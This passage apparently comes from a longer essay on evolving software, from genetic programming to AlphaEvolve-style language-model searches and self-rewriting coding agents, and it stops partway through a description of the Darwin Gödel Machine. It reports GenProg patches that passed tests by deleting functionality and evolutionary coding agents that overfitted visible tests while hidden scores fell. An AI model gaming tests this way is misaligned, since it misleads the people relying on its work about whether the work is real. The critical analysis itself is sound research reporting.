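Evolutionary methods were most useful to programmers when they started from software that already worked, an approach called genetic improvement. William Langdon and Mark Harman applied it to Bowtie2, a 50,000-line program that matches fragments of DNA against a genome. In 2015 they reported that the search, by changing only a few lines, had produced a version that was on average 70 times faster on the kind of data they had tuned it for, and slightly more accurate.

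Automatic bug repair works in a similar way. Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest described a method in 2009 that became known as GenProg:

1. Find a test that makes the program fail.
2. Mutate the program at random, mainly in the parts most likely to contain the fault. New code comes from elsewhere in the same program.
3. Keep a version that passes both the failing test and all the tests that worked before.
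4. Remove any changes that turn out to be unnecessary.

In 2012 the group reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs for about $8 each. Three years later, Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT examined the patches and judged that GenProg had correctly fixed only two of the bugs. Most of the other patches amounted to deleting the code that caused the trouble. For example, a patch can stop a program from crashing on a certain kind of file by removing its ability to open such files, and the tests may not check whether it can still open them.

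The compiler researcher John Regehr had raised a similar worry in the blog post *Should Software Evolve?* Evolving software reminded him of students who change their code more or less at random until it passes the tests. He thought it reasonable to evolve things that people can check from outside and never need to understand, such as engine valve timing, but not a compiler's core logic. He offered a public apology and several beers if the maintainers of GCC or LLVM accepted evolved patches five times.

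Companies eventually found a use for automatic repair. In 2018 Facebook described SapFix, a tool that proposed fixes for crashes in the company's apps. It generated some fixes from templates based on earlier human fixes and others by mutating the code. Engineers reviewed every fix before release. In such a repair, evolution produces a few lines of code, and people wrote the rest of the program.

| Work | Size of result | What people supplied | Where it levelled off |
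|---|---|---|---|
| AM (1976) | Hundreds of known concepts, each a short piece of Lisp | 250 heuristics, about 100 concepts, and a language suited to mathematics | When it reached fields that its heuristics did not suit |
| EURISKO (1976 to 1983) | New heuristics, chip designs and a winning fleet | A language for heuristics, and regular corrections by Lenat | When it rewrote its own control code, which caused bugs |
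| Koza's genetic programming (1987 to 2010) | Circuits, lenses and controllers, some of them patentable | Components, simulators and specifications | About one step up in quality for each tenfold increase in computing |
| Tierra (1990) | Self-copying programs of 22 to 80 instructions | The 80-instruction ancestor and the rules of its world | At shorter and faster copying |
| Avida (2003 experiment) | A logic function built from at least five simpler operations | A self-copying ancestor and rewards for nine functions | When an organism could perform all nine |
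| Program-synthesis benchmarks (2015 to 2021) | Programs of a few lines | Tasks, building blocks and examples of correct output | At 26 of 29 problems in one set and 17 of 25 in the other |
| AutoML-Zero (2020) | Two-layer neural networks with known refinements | The three-part structure, about 65 operations and the tasks | At methods that people already had |
| Genetic improvement and repair (2009 to 2018) | Changes of a few lines to programs of up to millions of lines | The whole original program and its tests | At small changes, many of which only satisfied the tests |

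## Why evolved programs stopped getting better

In 2018, Yampolskiy concluded that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help, and he defined what would count as a counterexample. A program is non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it, which is a fairly low bar for a field that hoped to replace programmers. "From scratch" means that the search doesn't start with an existing version of the program, though it may use ready-made libraries. The faster version of Bowtie2 doesn't count, because that search began with 50,000 lines of human-written code.

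Yampolskiy picked out a 2017 paper by Becker and Gottschlich as typical. It promised full software programs with minimal human guidance. The search took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and its code ended in meaningless stray characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. Yampolskiy conceded that it might be unfair to single out an unreviewed preprint. But he also cited a 2009 critique by Woodward and Bai, who reviewed the wider literature and found no evolved program with more than two nested loops.

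He then considered why, and found it hard to believe that thousands of researchers had all failed to implement evolution correctly. If their algorithms left out something important in Darwin's theory, he thought critics should specify and simulate it. He also doubted that simulated worlds are too simple, since the internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life seemed complex enough to him. According to Mind Matters, the published version of the paper also rejects the halting problem and inadequate fitness functions as explanations, because human programmers face them too and still make progress. A difficulty that people and evolutionary algorithms share can't by itself explain why only people write large programs.

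Of the possible explanations, Yampolskiy takes a lack of computing power most seriously. McCulloch and Pitts described artificial neurons in 1943, but for decades artificial neurons performed much worse than real ones. This turned out to be largely because nobody had enough data or fast enough computers.

### How much computation evolution used

Yampolskiy collected several estimates of what it would take to repeat biological evolution on a computer. One comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who counted neurons. They put the number in all the world's animals at about $10^{25}$, of which insects have about a tenth. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations to simulate one second of its activity. To fit a billion years of evolution into a one-year run, the computer must also work a billion times faster than life did, which gives

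$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}$$

operations per second. With cruder or more detailed models of a neuron, their range runs from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$. The best supercomputers of 2018 managed about $10^{17}$.

In another estimate, Mahoney counted the copying of DNA and the making of RNA and proteins, and arrived at about $10^{50}$ operations over three billion years. Mahoney put the combined speed of the world's computers at $10^{20}$ operations per second and assumed it would grow tenfold every five years. They would then match the biosphere's speed by about 2080, but at that speed they would need another three billion years to repeat the whole process. Finishing in one year would require roughly another half-century of growth.

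Even that might not be enough, because intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. People could only have evolved on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here is little evidence of how often it would evolve elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a reliable method might have to simulate many planets.

These numbers are reasonable as rough estimates, but they don't explain much about the failure to evolve an hour's worth of code. They estimate the computation needed to replay the history of life, including every bacterium. Yampolskiy connects the two by arguing that programming is as hard as artificial intelligence in general. That may be true of programming as a whole, but it can't be true of every program that takes an hour to write. In a discussion of Yampolskiy's paper on the forum of Peaceful Science, a site about science and religion, one participant complained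 that he had taken Shulman and Bostrom's figures and dropped their caveats. This is a little harsh, since Yampolskiy does quote their most important caveat, that the answer depends on how much computation a more efficient search could save.

He concludes that the space of working programs is "very large" and discrete. There is no program halfway between two programs that differ by one symbol, so a search can't always reach a better program through small changes that each raise the score. When it can't, it has to try combinations more or less blindly, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the change.

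Marks thinks these attempts failed because software lacks the creativity to write better software, whereas Yampolskiy thinks current search methods need too much computation. Yampolskiy expects that a general AI, once built, could evolve software by acting as an intelligent fitness function. On Marks's view, nobody could ever build that AI. Yampolskiy's survey therefore supports Marks's premise that attempts to evolve software have failed, but not his explanation.

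### Fragile programs and simultaneous edits

Koza himself said in 1994 that anyone who had debugged a program would doubt that random changes could produce a useful one. In a sorting program, changing a "less than" sign to a "greater than" sign makes it sort backwards, and deleting the instruction that moves on to the next item may make it run forever. Splicing programs together, called crossover, has a similar problem, because a fragment that adds to a running total is useless in a program that doesn't keep one.

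How easily random edits break a program depends on how the program is encoded. EURISKO's heuristics broke under such edits until Lenat spent years designing a new language for them. A population of programs can also find a sturdier encoding for itself. In *Emergence of Algorithmic Languages in Genetic Systems*, a simulation of a toy model, selection for working offspring was enough to produce an encoding in which small changes did less damage. Because the model was very small, it shows only that a sturdier encoding doesn't always require a designer.

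A more stubborn difficulty is the one Holloway illustrated with word ladders, that many useful changes only help once they are complete. Suppose a program lacks the statement x = x + 1, which consists of five symbols, or tokens. If the programming language has a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the chance that five random tokens will form this statement is

$$\left(\frac{1}{50}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{312{,}500{,}000}.$$

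Suppose a program is missing a piece five tokens long, and the position of those tokens is already known. A computer that tests a thousand candidates per second would need three or four days on average to find the piece. If the piece were ten tokens long, the search would take about three million years. A computer 300 million times faster could find only five more tokens in the same time, so more computation alone is a poor remedy.

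If each correct token raised the score, as each correct bit did in the search for a 20-bit password, the search would need only about 50 tries per token, or 250 in total. But whoever scored the password guesses knew the password, and someone who wants a new program has no copy of it to compare attempts with.

A search may also be able to reach a distant program by passing through programs that are no better than the current one. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming on Max* (2026) analyses both routes, a direct jump and a series of steps in which the score never falls. Steps that leave the score unchanged let the program accumulate edits while it keeps working. But an unchanged score doesn't show which edits are right, so searching the 312.5 million combinations this way would still take hundreds of millions of steps.

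Human programmers don't have this problem because they don't choose tokens independently. Someone who wants to add one to a counter writes all five tokens together. A search without a programmer would need another source of proposals that are more likely to be right. If one proposal in 10,000 were right, the same computer would find a correct one in about ten seconds.

A general preference for regular patterns can make useful mutations more likely, even if nobody knows the solution. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* reports simulations in which the mutations favoured patterns that short programs can generate. This sped up the search when the target was itself regular, and the speedup grew with the target's regularity. The largest targets were grids of only 256 bits, so the experiment is a long way from evolving software.

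### Bloat and lost information

Evolved programs also tend to bloat, meaning they get longer without getting better. For example, one program might have ten instructions, all of them necessary, and another might have the same ten plus 90 that have no effect, such as adding zero. If crossover replaces one instruction at random, it always damages the short program but damages the long one only a tenth of the time. The long program therefore has more working offspring, and its useless instructions spread through the population.

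In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) let programs evolve for 100,000 generations, and some grew to more than 100 million parts. He wanted to compare them with Richard Lenski's laboratory bacteria, which were still gaining beneficial mutations after 60,000 generations. The programs did not seem to evolve building blocks, meaning useful fragments that spread and combine into larger ones. Bloat appeared to have a limit, and the programs shrank in many generations. Presumably, once the useless part of a program is large enough, crossover almost never hits the useful part, so extra length brings no further protection.

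Building blocks were supposed to make crossover worthwhile. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) describes an earlier experiment in which Poli and Langdon recorded every pattern of code in an evolving population and how well the programs containing it scored. They found that the building blocks did not multiply exponentially. They thought chance and a small population might explain this, so it is weaker evidence than the long runs.

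Langdon and Wolfgang Banzhaf later found a further problem with large programs. In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (2022), they evolved populations of programs for up to a million generations to match a polynomial. Crossover produced programs of more than two billion instructions, nested up to 20,000 levels deep. The programs kept improving, but their depth limited the improvement because the effects of a change deep inside a program tend to disappear before they reach the output.

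Some operations in a program can erase the effect of a change below them. Multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other number is, and adding 1 to a number as large as $10^{20}$ usually makes no difference because the computer rounds the result. Suppose that each level has a 1% chance of erasing the effect of a change below it. A change 20 levels down will affect the output about 82% of the time, so small programs break too easily. A change 1,000 levels down will affect it only about once in 23,000 times. Selection can't favour a mutation that has no effect on the output, so it can't improve most of a very deep program.

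These runs also count against Yampolskiy's claim that nobody ran evolutionary algorithms for long periods because their results would quickly stop improving. Langdon had already done so by the time Yampolskiy wrote this. *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) reports that there were typically hundreds of improvements late in runs of 100,000 generations. The programs were learning to predict a chaotic series of numbers and reached four million instructions. So "stopped getting better" is too strong for some of these searches, which kept refining their answers to one fixed problem but did not go on to do anything else.

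A fixed penalty for length discourages bloat, and a limit on depth keeps instructions close enough to the output to affect it. Langdon and Banzhaf recommend what they call "open complexity" instead of deep nesting. Somebody has to choose such rules, but only once, so neither problem seems to require a person for each new improvement.

Because evolved programs were so hard to scale up to high-level software, *Digital Ecosystems* (2011) proposed having human developers write the components and using evolution only to find good combinations of them. This division of labour is practical, but the search would then depend on people for every new component.

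### Scores that mislead the search

A score can also lead a search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push their fingers further in, which would lower a score based on how far out their fingers were.

They tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and an evolved neural network controlled its movements. In the ordinary search, a robot's score depended on how close it was to the goal when its time ran out. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, so robots that entered them scored well but could get no closer.

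The alternative was novelty search, which rewarded a robot for ending up somewhere new. If $x$ is the robot's final position and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the nearest final positions of other robots, both current ones and earlier ones from an archive, its novelty is the average distance

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

The reward did not depend on the goal. The program checked whether a robot had reached it only to determine when to stop the search. As a control, Lehman and Stanley ran a search that gave robots random scores.

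| Maze | Solved with the distance score | Solved with novelty search | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

In the hard maze, scoring robots by their progress towards the goal worked no better than scoring them at random. Novelty search did well there because the walls left it few places to explore. Once robots had visited the dead ends, the only way to end up somewhere new was to get further through the maze. With two outer walls missing, robots could keep reaching new places in the empty space outside without learning anything about mazes.

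This limits how far the result applies to software. A program can produce new and useless output in endless ways, so a search for new programs is more like the maze without its outer walls. Lehman and Stanley also had to decide that only a robot's final position would count as its behaviour. That choice was easy for a maze, but the equivalent for a web browser is much less obvious.

People often get around misleading scores by rewarding intermediate steps, as the Avida experimenters did when they rewarded simpler functions on the way to EQU. Lehman and Stanley (2011) object in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that nobody may know the right steps toward an ambitious goal in advance, because most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". If so, human guidance is not a complete answer either, since people don't know which steps to reward. In the hard maze,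 changing the evaluator removed the obstacle without anyone having to mark out the route.

### Evaluators as complicated as the software

Large software is hard to score. Yampolskiy asks how anyone could write a fitness function for an operating system without using people to judge the candidates. In the published version of his paper, quoted in the Peaceful Science discussion, he says such a function may be as complex as the software itself, because it has to cover every way people might use the software.

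Human judges would be far too slow for a random search. If a person had spent one minute on each generation of the search that ended in "I love all humans", it would have taken eleven and a half years without a break. The search would have to produce much better candidates, so that people had only a few to judge.

This is probably the strongest argument for human involvement among the proposed causes, but it doesn't explain all the failures. Genetic programming struggled even where evaluators were easy to write. It is easy to check whether a program computes a checksum correctly, for example, yet by 2021 genetic programming had solved only 17 of the 25 newer textbook problems, so the way it varied programs was also at fault.

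People don't have a complete evaluator for an operating system either. They write tests for the failures they can think of, release the software, and find out about the rest from users' complaints. A program could learn from the same complaints. It would then depend on people to use the software and report its faults, but not to invent the next version. Whether an AI system can also write good tests is an empirical question, and Yampolskiy expects that a sufficiently general one could.

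### Whether the plateau counts against Darwin

Some readers thought Yampolskiy had found evidence against biological evolution. Mind Matters suggested that the success of evolved software might depend on "whether Darwinian theory is even the final account of evolution". A participant in the Peaceful Science discussion argued more directly that the genetic code did not evolve, because it is a digital code and genetic programming shows that highly functional digital codes can't evolve.

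Yampolskiy had given them some encouragement. He imagined predictions Darwin might have made if he had known about computers, and marked them false as of 2018. One was that simulated evolution would produce things as complex as living organisms. He also wrote that if software can't evolve because no gradual path leads to it, the current explanation of the origin of species would be wrong too. But he regarded the idea that Darwin's theory is wrong as an extraordinary claim, to consider only after ruling out every other explanation.

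His own estimates offer one answer to those readers. Even by the lowest estimate, the best supercomputer of 2018 would have needed about $10^{14}$ years to repeat a billion years of evolution. We should therefore expect a far shorter simulation to produce much less, and the failure would then be consistent with Darwin's theory.

Another answer is that programs and genomes respond differently to small changes. Biologists describe a fitness landscape, in which similar genomes are close together and fitter ones stand higher. Organisms usually survive a small change, so natural selection can climb gradually, whereas a landscape of computer programs may have sharp drops everywhere. Critics of the digital-code argument on the forum said that it generalises from human-designed computer programs to all codes. They also objected that Yampolskiy's totals ignore how physics and chemistry shape the biological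 landscape. They are right that one can infer little about how hard a search is from the number of possible combinations without also knowing the shape of the landscape.

The natural environment is also much richer than a simulated one. A rock in Second Life has a shape and a colour, while a real rock also has a chemistry that an organism might exploit, so Yampolskiy's suggestion that Second Life is more complex than the early Earth is hard to accept. Bird and Layzell evolved a physical circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers, a solution the search could not have found in a simulator without radio waves. Tierra and similar worlds contained only what their designers had put in, and Lehman and Stanley report that all of them struggled to keep producing anything new.

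Richer worlds may not be enough, though. Lehman and Stanley describe a disputed view in biology, associated with Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, that selection is not the main reason life became more complex. Gould argued that life began near the minimum complexity a cell needs to reproduce, so random change had more room to increase complexity than to reduce it. Strong selection might even hinder progress by removing inferior forms that would have led to better ones. If this view is right, researchers who made their programs compete harder for a higher score were copying a part of evolution that was not the main source of complexity.

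One participant in the forum's discussion of Yampolskiy's paper thought that software evolves if people count as part of its environment. Programmers try changes, users react, and the versions that work best survive, much as aircraft have developed since the Wright brothers. He suggested combining an evolutionary algorithm with software agents that could each do a particular kind of coding task, even if none of them had information about the overall goal. The agents would replace programmers in proposing changes that have a reasonable chance of working.

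## Language models as the source of new program variants

A language model can propose changes that have a reasonable chance of working. A random search would write the five-token statement x = x + 1 about once in 312.5 million tries. A language model picks each token based on the surrounding program and the tokens it has already written. If it gives the right token a probability of one half each time, it writes the statement once in $2^5$, or 32, tries on average.

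The odds still shrink as the change gets longer. A model that picks each correct token with probability $q$ writes a change of $n$ tokens with probability $q^n$. For 100 tokens, that is about one in $10^{30}$ when $q$ is 0.5, one in 170 when it is 0.95, and better than one in three when it is 0.99. A slightly better model can therefore make much longer changes. These figures are pessimistic, because many different pieces of code would usually work.

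Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that earlier self-improving programs were hard to scale up because they had to search enormous spaces of assembly-like code or raw network weights. Language models narrow the search to changes that are more likely to work.

### One cycle of the search

The best-known search of this kind is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that repeats thousands of times:

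1. *Choose parents.* The system takes one program from a database to improve, plus a few other programs as inspiration.
2. *Prompt the model.* The prompt contains those programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. It may also include equations or research papers.
3. *Write an edit.* The model explains its idea, then lists the lines to replace and their replacements.
4. *Run the evaluator.* The system applies the edit and tests the new program, starting with easy tests so that bad programs don't waste time on slow ones.
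5. *Store the result.* The program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

The paper illustrates this with a program that trains a neural network to recognize images. In one reply, the language model described the network as too small, extended it from three blocks to six, and switched to a training method that discourages large weights. Random mutation would hardly ever make several changes that fit together like this.

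### Evolution through Large Models and FunSearch

Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a language model to generate program variants in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). The model had learned from edits that programmers made to public code. In one test, they planted up to five bugs in a short program that checks whether a string of four bits contains an odd number of ones. The chance that a single random mutation would fix them all fell exponentially with each extra bug, and no mutation fixed all five. The model's success rate stayed roughly steady until the fifth bug.

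"Evolution through Large Models" used a language model to evolve Python programs that design simulated walking robots. This produced hundreds of thousands of working designs, although the model's original training data contained no programs for that simulator. The paper then used these designs to train another model, which could produce a robot to suit a given terrain.

In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch applied the method to an open mathematical problem. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid, with three positions in each direction, in which no three points lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. In two dimensions the largest cap set has four points, but in eight dimensions nobody knows the largest size. People wrote a program that adds points one at a time, and FunSearch evolved only the short function that decides which point to try next. It found a cap set of 512 points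 in eight dimensions, up from the previous record of 496.

FunSearch could evolve only 10 to 20 lines of Python, and it needed millions of proposals from a small model. According to Novikov and colleagues, it gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines in any language, needs only thousands of proposals, and does better with stronger models. The gain from stronger models matters for recursive self-improvement, which requires better models to be better at finding improvements.

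### What AlphaEvolve found

The ordinary way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers, takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it at two levels multiplies 4 × 4 matrices in 7 × 7, or 49. Other methods use fewer than 49, but they either don't extend to larger matrices or only work in a number system with two elements. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48, works for complex numbers, and extends to larger matrices. The discovery is more impressive than the reduction in multiplications, which for large matrices with $n$ rows grow as roughly $n^{2.79}$ instead of $n^{2.81}$.

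AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices, rather than searching for them directly. It started from a standard program that gradually adjusts numbers to reduce an error. After 15 mutations the program had, among other changes, a new way of choosing its starting numbers, random noise to help it explore, and a penalty that pushed its answers towards multiples of one half. Searches like this beat the best known result for 14 matrix sizes.

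Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Some of the improvements were very small, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

Another task was to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept another job, so its spare processor time goes to waste. Let $c$ be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and $m$ the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

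$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. If a job would use 40% of both resources, the score is −2.8. If it would use 40% of the processor capacity but only 10% of the memory, the score is −4.75. The rule therefore favours machines where the job uses both resources evenly. Google deployed it across its data centres and measured an average recovery of 0.7% of its total computing resources.

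AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that proposes its edits. Part of the training code splits large matrix multiplications into smaller blocks, and its speed depends on the block sizes. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing these sizes made the code 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The code presumably accounted for only about a twentieth of that time. The optimization took days instead of months.

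Here a model did help produce its successors, but Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say the feedback loop takes months. A 1% saving doesn't make the next model noticeably better at finding further savings. Still, the process doesn't have to stop where the self-optimizing compiler does, because each new model can propose edits that the previous one would have missed.

### How much the evolution adds

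Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time. Without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. In another version, a single small model proposed all the edits. Both changes made the results clearly worse, as did leaving out background information. But they ran each version only three times. They tested the removal of evolution on just two problems, one of which was matrix multiplication, and the small model on matrix multiplication alone.

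Later work suggests that the model matters more than the details of the evolutionary search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method could spend $20 per problem on Gemini 2.5 models. The first simple method, which asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best, equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, did so on six.

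The second method also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems. It did badly on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where it found 438 and AlphaEvolve found 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap doesn't show how much its evolutionary search contributed.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the edits that language models made to programs in 121 runs, using four systems and five models. The most common kind of edit was adjusting numerical settings. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

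They also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using 24 tests for each program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. In those 13 cases, the later stages of evolution achieved little that tuning couldn't. Larger changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

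### The method in 2026

Several groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports results that match or beat AlphaEvolve's on five of nine benchmarks. Pushmeet Kohli of Google wrote in 2026 that AlphaEvolve had improved error correction in DNA sequencing and the accuracy of disaster predictions. Jinju Hong of DigitalToday reports that, according to Google, it reduced DNA variant-detection errors by 30%. In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*), so it is now an ordinary engineering product, at least for problems that a computer can score.

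*Frontis-MA1* (2026) goes further by training the model that proposes the edits. A search procedure uses the model to write programs for machine-learning tasks and runs them, and training then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of program that scored well. On a benchmark based on past machine-learning competitions, the model's average medal rate rose from 39% to 61% after training, with the search procedure unchanged. The gains extended to a different benchmark, where the share of tasks on which it matched the best known result rose from 50% to 70%.

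The paper reports only one round of training and doesn't claim to have achieved recursive self-improvement. A second round that started from the improved model and gained at least as much would be better evidence of it.

### What people still supplied

| Search | Problem and evaluator | Starting code | Choice of what to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution through Large Models | Robots that travel far in a simulator | Simple hand-written designs | People wrote a rule that kept the best robot of each size and weight |
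| FunSearch, cap sets | A program that checks and counts the points | A program that builds the set, with a trivial function for ranking points | People wrote a rule that favoured high scores |
| AlphaEvolve, matrix multiplication | The fewest multiplications found, and how reliably | A standard search program | People wrote the database's rules |
| AlphaEvolve, data centres | A simulator with records of past jobs | The rule Google already used | The database's rules, then Google's decision to deploy the winner |
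| AlphaEvolve, Gemini training | Running time on real chips | The matrix code, with an expert-written rule to beat | The database's rules, then Google's decision to deploy the winner |
| *Frontis-MA1* | 5,758 tasks, many of them built automatically from public datasets and competitions | None needed, since the model can draft a first program | People designed the selection rules and the training method |

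People set up each search but did not have to write or approve individual edits. In the matrix search, the 15 mutations built on one another without a person choosing between them.

Setting up a search can still take a lot of thought. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. Gideoni and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on packing circles into a square, and it found the best published result in all three runs when they gave it expert advice, but in only one of three when they gave it a minimal description of the problem.

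The last row of the table is a partial exception. A program collected competition data, wrote the task descriptions and scoring code, and tested whether they worked. A language model then rejected poor tasks. Nobody wrote the 5,758 evaluators by hand, but people had still created the datasets and, for the competitions, decided what counted as success.

### The recombination objection

A defender of the creativity argument can accept all of these results and update the argument as follows:

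1. A language model learned what it knows about programming from code and text that people wrote.
2. It can only recombine what it learned.
3. So a search that uses it will run out of improvements when it has tried the useful combinations, until people write something new.

The search has beaten the best published result many times, so the second premise is wrong if it means that a model can only repeat solutions from its training text. The record cap set and the 48-multiplication method, for example, were new to mathematicians, who keep careful track of both problems. Memorization also can't explain how the simple methods matched AlphaEvolve on some problems, because the Gemini 2.5 models' knowledge ended in January 2025, months before AlphaEvolve's results came out.

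A more plausible version is that the new solutions use old techniques. This fits the matrix search fairly well, since adding noise and penalizing unwanted answers are familiar techniques, and AlphaEvolve found a combination that worked. But then recombining old techniques is enough to produce a better program, as it usually is for human programmers, who seldom invent new ones.

The supply of combinations is also very large. If a model knows 1,000 techniques and a program uses ten of them, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible selections, before counting the ways to arrange them. Most would be useless, so the useful ones could still run out. However, we can't infer how soon that might happen just from the fact that a model recombines old techniques.

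The best evidence for the objection comes from the uncertainty inequality, a problem where the aim is to make a certain bound as low as possible. AlphaEvolve lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The human reformulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. In this case, AlphaEvolve's search had nearly exhausted the possibilities that people had given it, as the third step of the argument predicts.

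This shows that somebody had to reformulate the problem, but it leaves open whether a language model could have done it. The searches ran inside a fixed formulation, so they could not change it. A proper test would ask a language model to propose new formulations and check whether any led to better bounds. The test would also have to rule out apparent improvements that come from changing the problem into an easier one.

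The third step also assumes that the stock of techniques stays fixed unless people add to it. Evolution through Large Models and Frontis-MA1 both trained a model on programs that a search had produced. An evaluator had scored those programs, and the scores contained information from a simulator or a processor that was not in the original training text. If a search finds a useful trick, the next model can learn it and combine it with others. The stock of techniques can therefore grow without people adding to it, though it is an open question whether this growth would continue or fade after a few rounds.

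### Whether the old plateau still counts

Language models have reduced the problem of random edits more than any other difficulty that held back genetic programming. The search that took over six million generations to print "I love all humans" is very weak evidence about systems that can write a working program at the first attempt. Bloat also seems milder. In Pelleriti and colleagues' mathematical runs, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting one, and in their competitive-programming runs it stayed about the same length.

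AlphaEvolve probably meets Yampolskiy's standard for a non-trivial program, which is an hour of a programmer's work. It doesn't always need an existing version to improve, because its starting code can consist of functions that only return a constant. One fair objection is that this isn't evolution from scratch, because a model trained on a huge amount of human code supplies far more than the ready-made libraries Yampolskiy allowed. That objection is about whether evolution or the model deserves the credit, not about whether the programs work.

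Misleading scores remain a problem. Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden test cases to recheck programs that four systems had written for programming contests. Two of the systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, raising the visible score without a matching improvement on the hidden tests. On one contest problem, ShinkaEvolve's visible score rose while its hidden rating fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve, another of the four, gained 1,606 points on the same problem, so the contest's tests do not fully explain ShinkaEvolve's drop.

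The need for an evaluator has changed least. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic way to score candidates. It can use a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, but they had not optimized it to rely on such grades. The old plateau is therefore poor evidence that programs can't propose better programs, but it is still fairly good evidence that a search will struggle where nobody can write a reliable test.

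## Programs that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve can rewrite Google's scheduling rule, but it doesn't change its own search procedure, which people wrote. A coding agent can edit its own scaffold, and since 2023 several groups have tested whether agents with frozen models can improve themselves this way.

### STOP

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program they called an improver. It takes some code and a scoring function, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also code, so it can take itself as input. Let $I_t$ be the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ the language model, and $\hat{u}$ a function that scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces. Then

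$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. One rewritten improver kept the three best solutions so far and varied how often it tried something new. GPT-4 also proposed some scaffolding techniques that researchers introduced only after its training data ended in 2021. That counts against the idea that a model can only repeat techniques from its training text, although these may have been fairly obvious next steps.

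The main test task was to learn a hidden rule about strings of bits from examples, some of them mislabeled. With GPT-4, the improver's solutions got better on average over one to three rounds, but with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral they got worse. Zelikman and colleagues then gave five new tasks to an improver that GPT-4 had rewritten. It beat the original improver on all five, but by very different margins. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic problem and from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem.

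They did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed. They also pointed out that an improver can get better at other tasks without getting better at improving itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a whole coding agent edit itself. Their system replaces the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with tests on coding tasks. The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. Each round works as follows:

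1. *Choose a parent.* The system picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
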